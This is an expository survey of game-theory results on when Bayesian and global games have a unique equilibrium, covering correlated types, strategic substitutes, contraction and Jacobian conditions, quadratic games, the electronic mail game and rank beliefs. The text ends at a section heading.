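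The lopsided equilibria can respond to policy in unexpected ways. For example, two firms each decide whether to develop a product. A firm earns 4 if it is alone in the market and 0.1 if both enter, and development costs are independent and exponentially distributed with a mean of 1. In the lopsided equilibrium, one firm invests 95% of the time and the other 25%. If the profit from sharing the market rises to 0.2, the second firm invests 42% of the time, but the first invests only 91% of the time, even though investing is now more profitable against any given behaviour of its rival. Dekel and Pauzner prove that in their model, such an increase always makes the more active firm invest less and the less active firm invest more. The more active firm invests less because the extra competition reduces its expected profit by more than the higher shared profit raises it.

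### When a higher type is less willing to act

At still higher correlations, cut-off rules themselves can fail in games of substitutes, because a player with a higher type expects more competition. In the game with *b* = −1 and *s* = 0.8, the expected competition can outweigh the direct benefit of a higher type once *r* exceeds about 0.895.

Suppose *r* = 0.95 and player 2 acts when its type is above 1.5. If player 1's type is 1.4, it thinks player 2 has a 35% chance of acting, so it expects to gain 0.05 by acting. If its type is 1.6, it thinks the chance is 65% and expects to lose 0.05. Player 1's best response is to act at types between 1.04 and 1.5, stay out between 1.5 and 1.96, and act above 1.96.

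"Act above 1.5" is therefore no longer an equilibrium, even though it treats the players alike and leaves the average type indifferent. Any symmetric equilibrium must use a more complicated rule. The lopsided equilibria remain and become more extreme, so that one player acts above almost exactly 1 and the other above almost exactly 2. At *r* = 0.95, an analyst who looked only for symmetric cut-offs would find one candidate, which is not an equilibrium.

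### Types as estimates of a common state

The conditions so far treat a type as a player's own payoff, but they also apply when players estimate a common state, if we treat each player's estimate as their type. With a public signal of precision *A* and private signals of precision *B*, the estimates have variance *B*/(*A*(*A* + *B*)) and correlation *B*/(*A* + *B*). Substituting these into the condition for complements with *b* = 1 and squaring both sides gives Morris and Shin's condition on public and private precision, except in the borderline case. More precise private signals favor a single equilibrium because they make the estimates both more varied and more correlated.

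The same substitution for *b* = −1 gives

(*A* + *B*)(*A* + 2*B*)/*B* < 2π.

With substitutes, precise public or private information can make the uniqueness condition fail. When *A* is 1, the condition holds only if the private precision is between about 0.40 and 1.24. Below that range, the players' estimates barely differ from the public signal, so the players know nearly the same thing, and above it the estimates are too highly correlated. When *A* exceeds about 1.08, no private precision satisfies the condition. If there is no public information, as with a flat prior, the condition requires private errors with a standard deviation of at least 0.56. Vanishing private errors, which select one equilibrium in global games with complements, are therefore among the worst cases for identical players with substitutes.

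### Random shocks to choice

In *Correlated Quantal Responses and Equilibrium Selection* (2001), Ui reached the complements condition in a different way, starting from quantal response equilibrium, a concept often used by economists who study laboratory experiments. Each player's payoff from each action receives a random shock that only that player sees, so players usually choose the better action but sometimes choose another. McKelvey and Palfrey, who introduced the concept in 1995, showed that there is a single equilibrium if the shocks are independent and large enough. To connect this result with Carlsson and van Damme's for small errors, Ui let one player's shocks be correlated with the other's.

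In his example, two players get 2 each if both choose the first action, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. With normal shocks that have a correlation of φ between the players, the equilibrium is unique if the variance of each shock is above

(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) × 9/(4π).

This is the complements condition with *b* = 3. It requires a variance of about 0.72 when the shocks are independent, but only 0.04 when their correlation is 0.9.

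High correlation works as it does in a global game. A player at the edge of the range where the first action is dominant believes the other player will choose it with a probability of roughly one half, and the deletion of dominated strategies can proceed from there. A very large variance produces the same belief, because the first action is dominant for the other player at about half of that player's possible shocks.

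Ui also compares private payoffs with a common state that each player observes with an error. At a correlation of 0.9 the difference is small, but at 0.1 a game with private payoffs requires a variance of 0.59 and a game with a common state requires 59. Weakly correlated signals of a common state are mostly noise, so players discount them heavily and their estimates differ little even if the signals differ a lot. Independence can therefore help when payoffs are private, but never when players are trying to learn the same fact.

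Small noise therefore does not guarantee a unique equilibrium, even with complements. Suppose *b* = 1 and each type consists of a common part with a standard deviation of 0.5 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.01. The types then have a correlation of 0.9996, which lowers the required spread to 0.006, so the equilibrium is unique. Without the common part, the types are independent and their spread is 0.01, far below the required 0.40, so there are several equilibria. Harsanyi used such tiny independent shocks in 1973 to show how players who each follow a definite rule can look to others as if they were randomising. Carlsson and van Damme noted in an appendix that his result and theirs are special cases of the same class of games.

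Beggs (2013), in *Dependence and Uniqueness in Bayesian Games*, showed that normal distributions and additive errors are not essential. He models the dependence between players' signals with a copula, a function that describes how variables move together separately from how each is distributed. In symmetric games, when signals are highly but not perfectly dependent, players choose their risk-dominant actions at all but a vanishingly small set of signals.

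### Neighbours on a circle

In *Heterogeneity and Uniqueness in Interaction Games*, Morris and Shin distinguish local from global heterogeneity. With local heterogeneity, each player deals with others who are similar but not identical, and even slight differences can produce a single equilibrium. With global heterogeneity, everyone faces the same broad mix of players, and the differences have to be large to have this effect. Raising *r* moves the two-player example from global towards local heterogeneity.

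The distinction applies even when nobody is uncertain. *Interaction Games* (Morris, 1997) describes players who sit in a circle and each make a single choice, whether to invest, that applies to both neighbours. For each neighbour, investing costs 2 and returns 3 if that neighbour also invests and conditions are favourable for the player. Everybody knows that conditions are favourable for everyone except player 1. Player 1 therefore does not invest. Even if player 3 invests, player 2 would get 1 − 2 = −1 in total from investing, so player 2 does not invest either. The same reasoning then applies to player 3, and so on around the circle until nobody invests.

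A two-player game with private information has the same structure. The odd-numbered players become one player's possible types, and the even-numbered players become the other's. Each type thinks the opponent's two adjacent types are equally likely. High correlation between types corresponds to interacting only with one's neighbours.

The chain reaction depends on what share of a group's interactions stay within the group. Morris calls a group *p*-cohesive if each member has at least a proportion *p* of its interactions entirely within the group. Investing is worthwhile for a player if at least two thirds of its partners invest. On the circle, a player at the end of any block of neighbours has only half of its interactions inside the block, so no block can keep investing. If there are instead 100 players and every pair is equally likely to interact, the 99 players other than player 1 have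 98/99 of their interactions with each other, so they can all keep investing and a second equilibrium exists.

With substitutes, the chain reaction around the circle does not settle the outcome. Suppose four players sit in a circle, acting is worthwhile only if neither neighbour acts, and player 1 always stays out. Then either players 2 and 4 act while player 3 stays out, or player 3 acts while players 2 and 4 stay out. Player 2 knows that player 1 will stay out but still has to guess what player 3 will do.

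### Does more variety always weaken feedback?

*On Payoff Heterogeneity in Games with Strategic Complementarities* argues that heterogeneity does not always eliminate multiple equilibria in games with complements, although economists sometimes treat it as a general cure. The paper considers a large population in which everyone knows the distribution of payoffs and individual differences are uncorrelated (*r* = 0). It measures feedback by how much the average action rises when players expect it to rise by one unit. Multiple equilibria require feedback of at least 1 at some level of the expected average action.

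When players choose between two actions, feedback is the density of players near the point of indifference multiplied by how far that point moves. A flatter distribution of players lowers the upper bound on this product. If players instead choose an amount, and none of them chooses the minimum or maximum, feedback is the average of their individual responses. Spreading out their characteristics raises this average if the response is a convex function of the characteristic, and lowers it if the function is concave.

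One of the paper's examples is a model of industrialisation in which people divide their labour between farming and manufacturing, and manufacturing becomes more productive as more labour goes into it. In one version, a person with ability *z* supplies (*zQ*/2)² units of labour to manufacturing, where *Q* rises with the average supply. If everyone has ability 1, the average is *Q*²/4. If half the population has ability 0.5 and half has 1.5, mean ability is unchanged, but average labour and the feedback are both 25% higher at any given *Q*. In one of the paper's numerical cases of this kind, greater variety in ability creates multiple equilibria where there had been one.

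"Heterogeneity" is also ambiguous. A population with half its members at 0 and half at 1 has a larger variance than one spread evenly between 0 and 1, but each member is identical to half of the population. In a game with two actions, the split population can easily have more equilibria, because many players can switch at once. The results with normal types avoid this problem because a larger *s* always lowers the highest density.

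The correlation formulas still hold under this objection because they concern a choice between acting and not acting, but the objection limits what they imply for players who choose prices or quantities. Even when players have only two actions, the paper expresses doubt that real differences are often large enough. In a currency crisis, for example, traders would have to differ so much that many would keep the currency even when they knew that others were successfully attacking it.

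### Global games with substitutes

Carlsson and van Damme's theorem for two players and two actions is consistent with the negative result for substitutes, although it does not assume complements. The theorem selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, and identical players with substitutes do not have one. With *b* = −1 and a cost of 1 for both firms, the product of losses is (θ − 1)(2 − θ) whichever firm enters, so the two equilibria tie at every state. In the investment game with complements, the equilibria tie only at θ = 1/2.

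A difference in costs determines which firm enters when only one can profit. Suppose firm 1 still has a cost of 1 but firm 2 has a cost of 1.2, both firms know this, and each sees θ with a small private error and a flat prior. Firm 2 cannot profit at signals below 1.2 even if it enters alone, so firm 1 can safely enter at signals above 1 and somewhat below 1.2. At signals just above 1.2, firm 2 must then expect that firm 1 may enter, so it stays out. That makes it safe for firm 1 to enter at slightly higher signals, and the same reasoning repeats until firm 1 enters at every signal above 1 and firm 2 enters only above 2.2.

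The process continues only because the firms' costs differ. At a signal *t*, firm 1 will enter if it believes firm 2 will stay out with probability at least 2 − *t*. Firm 2 will stay out if it believes firm 1 will enter with probability at least *t* − 1.2. These two minimum probabilities add up to 0.8. At the edges of the ranges already settled, the probabilities the firms can assign to these events add up to 1, so there is always some position of the edges at which both firms' beliefs exceed the minimum. With equal costs, the minimum probabilities also add up to 1, which leaves no slack to keep the process going.

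There is a single equilibrium only if the errors in the firms' signals are small compared with the cost difference. When the cost difference is 0.2, errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 are small enough. With a standard deviation of 0.1, there is a second equilibrium with the firms' roles reversed, where firm 2 enters at signals above 1.2 and firm 1 only at signals above 2. Firm 1 would like to enter at signals between 1 and 1.2, but with the larger errors it cannot be confident that firm 2's signal is also in that range.

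Deletion is harder to carry out with more than two players. *A dominance solvable global game with strategic substitutes* (Harrison and Jara-Moroni, 2015) gave a condition under which it works for three players with two actions. Nobody had previously derived a single equilibrium with substitutes from deletion alone, which Harrison and Jara-Moroni considered a weakness of the approach. Their 2021 paper showed that unequal payoffs restore selection for any number of players with two actions as the errors vanish. Each player has its own cut-off, and the order of the cut-offs follows from the payoffs. If three firms have costs of 1, 1.1 and 1.2, and each entrant lowers the others' profits by 1, the firms enter above 1, 2.1 and 3.2 respectively. The result does not cover firms with exactly equal payoffs, and using it requires knowing who has the advantage.

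In Hoffmann and Sabarwal's model, some players may want to act with the crowd and others against it, and a player's preference between the two may change with the state. The model needs a dominance region at only one end, and that region need only cover all players but one. Higher states do not have to favour higher actions. But the selected equilibrium must be p-dominant, with a low enough *p*, on an interval of states that reaches into the dominance region.

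This requirement becomes stricter as the number of players grows. With *N* players, a flat prior and uniform errors, the proof can use only the fact that all the other signals are below a player's own with probability at least 1/*N*. This bound is one half for two players but one tenth for ten, so the selected action has to remain best even when the player is far from sure what the others will do. Hoffmann and Sabarwal relax the requirement for players who sort their opponents into a few groups and assume that everyone in a group has the same signal. A player who distinguishes only between "me" and "the others" faces the same condition as in a two-player game. They justify this grouping as a mental short cut, similar to stereotyping, or as a description of groups that do share information. They also report that Morris and Shin constructed a game of substitutes in which the global games method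 fails to select a single outcome.

Some games have complements in one range and substitutes in another. For example, a restaurant may be unappealing when empty and unpleasant when packed. Karp, Lee and Mason (2007) studied a global game of this kind and found that if congestion is severe enough, people do not follow cut-off rules, and a more favourable signal can make them less likely to go because they expect a crowd. The same reversal occurs in the two-player game at *r* = 0.95.

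Goldstein and Pauzner's bank-run model also mixes coordination and congestion incentives, but it still has a single equilibrium. If a bank can pay out 60% of its deposits at short notice, depositors who withdraw get all their money back when 60% of depositors withdraw, and 60% of it on average when everyone does. A depositor who stays gets nothing in either case. Withdrawals beyond 60% therefore reduce the advantage of withdrawing but never make staying the better choice. On an airline route that supports only one carrier, by contrast, a rival's entry turns a firm's profit into a loss.

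## Continuous choices and many players

In most of the games so far, players chose whether to act, and those near their cut-off could switch after a tiny change in their expectations. A firm that chooses how much to produce can instead adjust its output slightly. If payoffs are curved enough, these responses are too weak to support a second equilibrium, whatever the players know and however their types are correlated.

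For example, suppose each of *N* players chooses a number *x*, and a player of type *t* gets

*tx* − *x*²/2 + *bx* × (the sum of the others' choices).

A player's marginal payoff is its gain per unit from a small increase in its own choice. Here, the marginal payoff falls by 1 for each unit the player already chooses (the player's own curvature) and changes by *b* for each unit any other player chooses (the cross-effect). As before, *b* is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. If nothing limits the choices, a player's best response is *t* plus *b* times the total it expects the others to choose.

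### Curvature and cross-effects

Su and Xu prove that there is a single equilibrium under two assumptions and a condition that combines them. The first assumption is that payoffs are strongly concave, meaning that each player's marginal payoff falls by at least some fixed amount for every unit increase in its own choice. The second is that cross-effects are bounded, meaning that a one-unit change in one player's choice can change another player's marginal payoff only by up to some maximum amount.

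If a rival changes its choice by one unit, a player's best response changes by at most the cross-effect divided by the player's own curvature. Both bounds hold for every combination of types, so they still hold when a player averages over what the others might know. Su and Xu collect these ratios in a matrix with a row for each player responding, a column for each rival whose change it responds to, and zeros on the diagonal. If the matrix's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1, then best responses are a contraction in suitable units for each player's changes, so there is exactly one equilibrium.

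Individual ratios can be larger than 1. Suppose player 1's best choice moves by 3 for each unit that player 2 moves, while player 2's best choice moves by only 0.1 for each unit that player 1 moves. If both start one unit away from equilibrium and respond to each other at the same time, the sizes of their errors are as follows.

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 |
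| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Player 1 overreacts to player 2, but player 2 hardly reacts to player 1, so every two rounds multiply the errors by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. The spectral radius is the square root of 0.3, about 0.55. Su and Xu's own example has cross-effects of 2 and 0.4 and a spectral radius of about 0.89.

Su and Xu's theorem compares all strategies, including discontinuous ones and ones in which higher types choose less. Mason and Valentinyi's theorem, by contrast, needs conditions that make best responses monotone. Su and Xu do assume that types and choices lie in bounded sets.

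### When the assumed distribution of types is wrong

An analyst rarely knows the true distribution of types. Because best responses contract, Su and Xu can also bound how far an error in the assumed distribution moves the equilibrium.

They measure the mistake by the Kantorovich distance, which is the least total work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the probability moved times the distance it moves. Take each type's beliefs about the other players under the true distribution and under the assumed one, and let *D* be the largest distance between them for any type. Suppose all players have the same own curvature *C*, and each row of the matrix of ratios adds up to at most *F*, which is below 1. Let *L* be the most that a player's marginal payoff can change per unit of change in the others' types, either directly or through their choices. The error in any player's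 equilibrium choice is then at most

*LD* / (*C*(1 − *F*)).

The factor 1/(1 − *F*) accounts for players responding to one another's altered choices. These responses can at most double the original error when *F* = 0.5, and can multiply it by up to ten when *F* = 0.9.

Su and Xu illustrate the result with two firms that choose outputs. Suppose the price is 2 minus total output, and a firm with type *t* pays *tq* + *q*²/2 to produce *q*. Types are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, but the analyst assumes a joint distribution with a correlation of 0.3. A firm with *t* = 0 produces 0.542, but the analyst predicts 0.527. This error of 0.015 is the largest for any type. The bound on the error is 0.025, since *L* = 1/3, *D* = 0.15, *C* = 3 and *F* = 1/3.

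A single unusual type can make the first bound large, so a second bound limits the average error instead. It holds if the analyst is right about how each player's own type is distributed, even if the analyst is wrong about how the types are related. The root-mean-square error is then at most a constant times the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. In the two-firm example, this bound is about 0.028 and the actual error is about 0.009.

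Both bounds compare two games in which all players have a common prior, so they do not cover players who are unsure what the others believe.

### A condition on all players at once

Su and Xu limit the size of cross-effects and ignore their sign. Ui's *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium and Variational Inequalities* (2015; journal version 2016) gives a condition that takes the sign into account, the one that linear Cournot competition met earlier. The Jacobian of the payoff gradient, a matrix showing how each player's marginal payoff responds to each player's choice, must be negative definite at every combination of choices and in every state. There is then at most one equilibrium, and exactly one if choices are also bounded or payoffs are quadratic.

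When the players change their choices slightly, their marginal payoffs change too. To check negative definiteness, we multiply each player's change in choice by the change in its marginal payoff and add up the products. The sum must be negative for every possible combination of small changes.

The proof compares two supposed equilibria, *x* and *x*′. In the first, no player gains by moving towards its choice in *x*′. In the second, no player gains by moving back towards its choice in *x*. Write *G* for a player's marginal payoff. Averaged over types, *G*(*x*) × (*x*′ − *x*) is then at most zero for each player, and *G*(*x*′) × (*x*′ − *x*) is at least zero. Subtracting one from the other and adding up over the players gives

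the average of Σ (*G*(*x*′) − *G*(*x*)) × (*x*′ − *x*) ≥ 0.

But negative definiteness makes this sum negative whenever the choices differ. So the two equilibria must be the same, except perhaps for types that occur with probability zero.

Ui's result extends two older ones. Rosen (1965) proved a version for games without private information, and Radner (1962) proved one for teams, whose members share one payoff but have different information. The Jacobian is symmetric in Radner's case, but Ui shows that uniqueness does not need this symmetry.

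Neither Ui's condition nor Su and Xu's depends on the distribution of types. If either holds, a public signal cannot restore multiple equilibria as it does in global games. Signals unrelated to payoffs, such as a mediator's private recommendations, also cannot lead the players to a different outcome.

### Comparing the two conditions

In the *N*-player example, each row of Su and Xu's matrix contains *N* − 1 entries of size |*b*|, so the contraction condition is |*b*|(*N* − 1) < 1. Ui's condition can fail in two ways. If all players raise their choices by one unit, each marginal payoff changes by −1 + *b*(*N* − 1), which is negative only if *b* < 1/(*N* − 1). If one player raises its choice by one unit and another lowers its choice by the same amount, the first player's marginal payoff changes by −1 − *b*, which is negative only if *b* > −1.

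| Players | Contraction: *b* between | Ui's condition: *b* between |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 |
| 3 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −1 and 0.5 |
| 10 | −0.11 and 0.11 | −1 and 0.11 |
| 100 | −0.01 and 0.01 | −1 and 0.01 |

Ui's range cannot be widened in this example. Suppose that all types are 0 and choices must lie between −1 and 1. Then everyone choosing 0 is always an equilibrium. If *b* is above 1/(*N* − 1), everyone choosing 1 is also an equilibrium. If *b* is below −1, there is also an equilibrium in which player 1 chooses 1, player 2 chooses −1 and the rest choose 0.

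With ten players and *b* = −0.5, Ui's condition holds but the contraction condition fails, since 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. As in the earlier three-player game of substitutes, players may not find the single equilibrium. If all ten start 0.01 above it and respond to one another at the same time, they next choose 0.045 below it and then 0.2 above it. Reasoning does not help either. When all types are 0 and choices lie between −1 and 1, iterated deletion removes nothing, because every choice in that range is a best response to something the others might do. Players do reach the equilibrium if they adjust more cautiously, for example by moving only a fifth of the way towards their best responses in each round.

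The two-player game with cross-effects of 3 and 0.1 seems to show the reverse, since the contraction condition holds but the Jacobian is not negative definite. If both players raise their choices by one unit, their marginal payoffs change by −1 + 3 = 2 and −1 + 0.1 = −0.9, which add up to more than zero. In this form, neither condition implies the other. Su and Xu make the same point with their example, which has cross-effects of 2 and 0.4.

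However, Ui also allows the analyst to multiply each player's payoff by a positive number before checking the Jacobian. This doesn't change any best response, so the equilibria stay the same. Multiplying player 2's payoff by 30 in the first game, or by 5 in Su and Xu's, makes the Jacobian negative definite. If each player chooses a single number and Su and Xu's condition holds, a standard theorem about matrices (the diagonal stability of M-matrices) implies that suitable multipliers exist. The weighted version of Ui's condition therefore covers all these games and many more. Su and Xu's stricter condition also ensures that simultaneous best responses converge and that the error bound holds.

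### Quadratic games

Lambert, Martini and Ostrovsky (2018) show in *Quadratic Games* that there is a single equilibrium with almost no limit on the cross-effects. Payoffs are quadratic, as in the example above, and players may choose any number, positive or negative. If each player has finitely many possible signals, the signals can be correlated in any way and the cross-effects can be uncertain.

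An equilibrium is then a solution to a system of linear equations. Each unknown is a player's choice after receiving a particular signal, and each equation makes one of these choices a best response. The system has exactly one solution unless its matrix is singular. Lambert and colleagues multiply all cross-effects by a common factor and show that the matrix is singular for only finitely many values of this factor. In this sense, the equilibrium is "generically" unique. In the *N*-player example with known types, the only exceptions are *b* = −1 and *b* = 1/(*N* − 1).

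The result depends on choices being unlimited. Suppose two players have *b* = 2 and known types of 1. If they may choose any number, the only equilibrium is for both to choose −1. If choices must lie between −10 and 10, "both choose 10" and "both choose −10" are also equilibria. Without limits, players who expect high choices from each other would keep raising their own, so there is no equilibrium with high choices. The equilibrium at −1 is also odd, because a higher type leads both players to choose less even though their choices are complements.

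When signals can take infinitely many values, as with normal distributions, the theorem is weaker. It also requires certain conditional expectations to be linear, as they are for normal distributions. Lambert and colleagues show that there is then generically one linear equilibrium, in which each player's choice is a constant plus a multiple of its signal. (The constant and the multiple can depend on a second signal with finitely many values.) No player gains by switching to any other strategy, linear or not, but the theorem doesn't rule out other equilibria that are nonlinear.

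Two players with *b* = 4 show how this can happen. Their types follow a standard normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.5. In the only linear equilibrium, a player of type *t* chooses −*t*. There are infinitely many other equilibria, in which both players add *k*(*t*² − 1) to these choices, where *k* is any number except zero. A player of type *t* expects the other's addition to be 0.25*k*(*t*² − 1) on average, and multiplying this by *b* = 4 gives *k*(*t*² − 1), so each player's addition is a best response to the other's. A player of type 2 chooses −2 in the linear equilibrium and −2 + 3*k* in the others, so this player could choose any number. If strategies must have finite variance, such nonlinear equilibria appear at this correlation only when the size of *b* is 4, 8, 16 and so on.

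Ui's condition rules them out because it compares all strategies with finite variance. This matters for a model of communication in networks by Calvó-Armengol, de Martí and Prat (2015), in which each player wants its choice to be close to its own target and to the choices of others. They found a single linear equilibrium, but Ui notes that it was not known whether other equilibria existed. Ui's unweighted condition shows that it is the only one for some networks. The weighted version shows this for all of them, because each player's weights on the others add up to less than 1, which is enough for suitable multipliers to exist.

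Lambert and colleagues also study games of this kind, known as beauty contests, in which players do not know how much the others care about matching. Replacing an uncertain weight with its average can give the wrong forecast. Suppose every player's target is the same unknown state, and a player's best estimate of that state is half its signal. Each player knows its own weight on matching the others' average choice, which is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. If the weights are independent across players, players choose 0.33 times their signal on average, as they would if every weight were 0.5. If all players always have the same weight, the average falls to 0.28.

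### What happens as the number of players grows

If *b* stays the same for every pair, adding players tightens the contraction condition for both complements and substitutes, but tightens Ui's condition only for complements. If players instead respond to the average of the others' choices, each cross-effect is *b*/(*N* − 1). The contraction condition is then |*b*| < 1 for any number of players. Ui's condition is −(*N* − 1) < *b* < 1, so with substitutes it becomes easier to meet as the population grows.

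The error bound becomes useless before the contraction condition fails. With ten players, doubling the size of the cross-effect from 0.05 to 0.1 raises *F* from 0.45 to 0.9 and the factor 1/(1 − *F*) from 1.8 to 10. For complements, this amplification can be real, since a rise in all players' choices reinforces itself. For substitutes, the factor greatly overstates the effect of such a rise, because the players' responses partly cancel it.

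The equilibrium is generically unique for any number of players, but this can be of little use for prediction. With ten players and a known common type *t*, the exceptional value is *b* = 1/9, or about 0.111. At *b* = 0.11, each player chooses 100*t* in the only equilibrium. At *b* = 0.112, each chooses −125*t*. An analyst would need to know *b* extremely accurately to predict even the direction of the choices. As players are added, the exceptional value 1/(*N* − 1) moves towards zero, so weaker complements can cause this problem.

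Uniqueness also depends on who affects whom. If players sit in a circle and each is affected only by its two neighbours, the contraction condition is |*b*| < 1/2, however many players there are. But with an even number of players, Ui's condition also requires *b* to be above −1/2, so substitutes lose their advantage. For example, with four players, *b* = −0.6, types of 0 and choices between −1 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which choices alternate between 1 and −1 around the circle, because each player's neighbours both do the opposite. If players on opposite sides of the circle also affect each other, this equilibrium disappears, since the two players choosing 1 now discourage each other. The only equilibrium left is for everyone to choose 0, so in this case more interaction makes the outcome easier to predict.

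The conditions can differ widely when firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Suppose the price falls by 1 for each unit of total output, and a firm's marginal cost rises by *c* for each unit it produces. The contraction condition then requires fewer than 3 + *c* firms. Su and Xu's example has three firms, which meets this requirement whenever *c* is positive, but with ten firms, *c* would have to be above 7. Ui's condition does not limit the number of firms. Lambert and colleagues prove that their version always has exactly one equilibrium, not just generically, even if firms are unsure how steeply the price falls and their signals are correlated in any way.

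They also analyze this equilibrium in a large market with several groups of firms, where firms in the same group see the same signal and demand grows in proportion to the number of firms. As that number grows, total surplus per firm approaches the most a planner could achieve by giving every firm a rule for responding to its own signal. This can still be much less than the firms could achieve by pooling their information. For example, suppose all firms have the same constant marginal cost and belong to one of two groups, each of which sees the result of a different coin toss. The efficient output is 100 if the coins match and 0 if they do not. Neither group learns anything about demand from its own coin, so as the number of firms grows, total output (scaled to the size of the market) approaches 50 whether or not the coins match.

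## When a unique equilibrium is still a poor forecast

A proof that a game has one equilibrium takes the players' beliefs about one another as given. An analyst can find out roughly what depositors think of a bank, and perhaps what they think other depositors think. But nobody can observe the whole chain of beliefs about beliefs, and in some games the outcome depends on the part that can't be observed.

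### The electronic mail game

The standard example is Rubinstein's electronic mail game of 1989. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007), use a version with the payoffs of the investment game, in which a player who acts gets θ if the other also acts and θ − 1 if not. The state θ is −0.4 or 0.4 with equal probability, and only player 1 sees it. If θ is 0.4, player 1's computer sends a message to player 2's. Player 2's computer confirms receipt, player 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1/2 chance of being lost. Each player then decides whether to act, knowing only how many messages their own computer has sent and received.

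If player 2 has received nothing, they think that θ is −0.4 with probability 2/3. Even if player 1 acts whenever θ is 0.4, acting would lose player 2 an average of 0.8, so player 2 stays out. If player 1 has sent one message and heard nothing back, they know that θ is 0.4, but think that the message got lost with probability 2/3 and the reply with probability 1/3. Player 2 stays out if the message got lost, so player 1 can expect at most 0.4 − 2/3 = −0.27 from acting and stays out too. The same reasoning applies to player 2 after receiving one message, and then to every later stage, so neither player ever acts, however many messages arrive.

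A player whose computer has handled a hundred messages knows that θ is 0.4, knows that the other player knows it, and so on through a hundred levels. If the players had common knowledge of θ, "both act" would be an equilibrium. More reliable computers would not help, because even if only 1% of messages got lost, each player would still think it slightly more likely than not that the other had missed the latest message, and acting when θ is 0.4 is worthwhile only if the other acts with probability at least 0.6.

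Weinstein and Yildiz then replace −0.4, the alternative to 0.4, with 1.2. When the state is 1.2, player 1 acts whatever player 2 does. A player 2 who has received nothing thinks the state is 1.2 with probability 2/3, and therefore acts. A player 1 who has sent one message thinks with probability 2/3 that player 2 has received nothing and will act, so expects to gain at least 0.07 by acting. The same reasoning applies to each later type, so every type acts. Two players who have exchanged a hundred messages both stay out in the first version and both act in the second. The versions differ only in a state that both players have ruled out, and that each knows the other has ruled out.

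### What small changes in beliefs can do

An action is rationalizable for a type if it survives iterated deletion. Weinstein and Yildiz generalise the example to all games with finitely many players and actions, under the richness assumption that each action is best in some possible state, whatever the other players do. If an action is rationalizable for a type from a model with finitely many types, then for any *k* there is another type that has almost the same beliefs at the first *k* levels and for which this action is the only rationalizable one. It remains the only one under further small changes in beliefs.

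When a game has several possible outcomes, economists often add a criterion for choosing among them, such as that players choose the equilibrium with the highest payoffs. The theorem implies that no such criterion adds a prediction that still holds if the analyst is slightly wrong about players' beliefs. Weinstein and Yildiz write that the only predictions that do are those true of all rationalizable strategies, which the analyst could have made without the criterion.

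If deletion leaves each type with a single action, small changes in beliefs do not affect the equilibrium forecast. But a game can have a unique equilibrium and still have many rationalizable actions. In matching pennies, heads and tails are each a best response to something the other player might do, so deletion removes nothing. By the theorem, a small change in beliefs at some high level can make heads a player's only rationalizable choice, and another small change can make it tails.

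Such changes don't require an odd message system, since even a public signal that barely affects anyone's estimate can move the cut-off. In a version of the investment game that Weinstein and Yildiz take from Morris and Shin, the errors in all the signals shrink, but those in the private signals shrink much faster. The single cut-off then approaches 0.71 if the public signal is 0.4 and 0.29 if it is 0.6. Players whose private signals are close to 0.4 therefore stay out when the public signal is 0.4 and invest when it is 0.6.

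How worrying this is depends on what counts as a small change. In both versions of the mail game, θ is 0.4 only half the time, and the first ten messages all arrive in only one in 1,024 of those games. In their theory of robustness, Kajii and Morris call two games close only if their prior probabilities are similar. By that standard, both versions are far from the game in which it is common knowledge that θ is 0.4. Weinstein and Yildiz report that games close in this sense can select "neither acts", the risk-dominant outcome, but not "both act". They accept this standard when a known lottery produces the players' information, but they think many real situations have no such lottery and that economists then invent one to describe the players' beliefs.

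Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects to the richness assumption, which in effect drops everything the players commonly know about payoffs. He argues that this makes the test needlessly demanding in many settings. For instance, the second version of the mail game works only because the players can conceive of a state at which acting is dominant. If everyone knew that θ could never exceed 0.9, no change in beliefs could make acting the only rationalizable choice.

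The problem is worse in repeated games. *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, by Weinstein and Yildiz, shows that a slight change in players' beliefs can make any feasible combination of payoffs the only rationalizable one, provided it gives each player at least what they could secure alone. This holds even if the players have no doubt about the payoffs of the repeated game or how much each of them cares about the future.

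### Beliefs about one's rank

Global games give definite answers even though the outcome can depend on the hundredth level of beliefs. *Common belief foundations of global games* (Morris, Shin and Yildiz, 2016) traces those answers to players' rank beliefs. A player's rank belief is the probability it gives to its own payoff parameter being higher than the other's. There is approximate common certainty of rank beliefs when, roughly, the players are nearly certain what these beliefs are, nearly certain that the others are nearly certain, and so on. The paper proves that each player then has a single rationalizable action.

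The investment game shows why this is enough. Suppose every player thinks, at every signal, that its own signal is the higher one with probability *q*, and everyone is certain of this. Let *k* be the lowest signal at which acting survives deletion. At best for a player with this signal, the other player acts whenever the other's signal is higher, which has probability 1 − *q*. The expected payoff from acting is then at most *k* − 1 + (1 − *q*) = *k* − *q*, so *k* cannot be below *q*. The same argument, starting from high signals, shows that everyone acts at signals above *q*. The cut-off is therefore *q*, whatever the shape or size of the errors. In a global game with small errors, *q* is 1/2, the familiar cut-off.

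This result does not contradict the theorem of Weinstein and Yildiz, because when their altered beliefs overturn the forecast, common certainty of the original rank beliefs must have failed at some level. An analyst can use the result to decide which beliefs to ask about. An earlier draft, *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007), already gave conditions for uniqueness that do not refer to the relative precision of public and private signals. The motivation was partly practical. In slides for the same work, Morris and Shin list, as one recent criticism, that we may not know what the theory's "noisy" signals correspond to in real life.

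But rank beliefs need not be 1/2. *Investor Sentiments* (Izmalkov and Yildiz, 2008) drops the assumption of a common prior, so each player can think the other is probably the more optimistic one. If both players put this probability at 60%, *q* is 0.4 and the cut-off falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The cut-off stays at 0.4 even as the errors in the players' signals vanish. An analyst who knew the payoffs exactly and knew that everyone's signals were nearly perfect, but assumed rank beliefs of 1/2, would predict the wrong outcome for every state between 0.4 and 0.5.

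### Predicting a range instead

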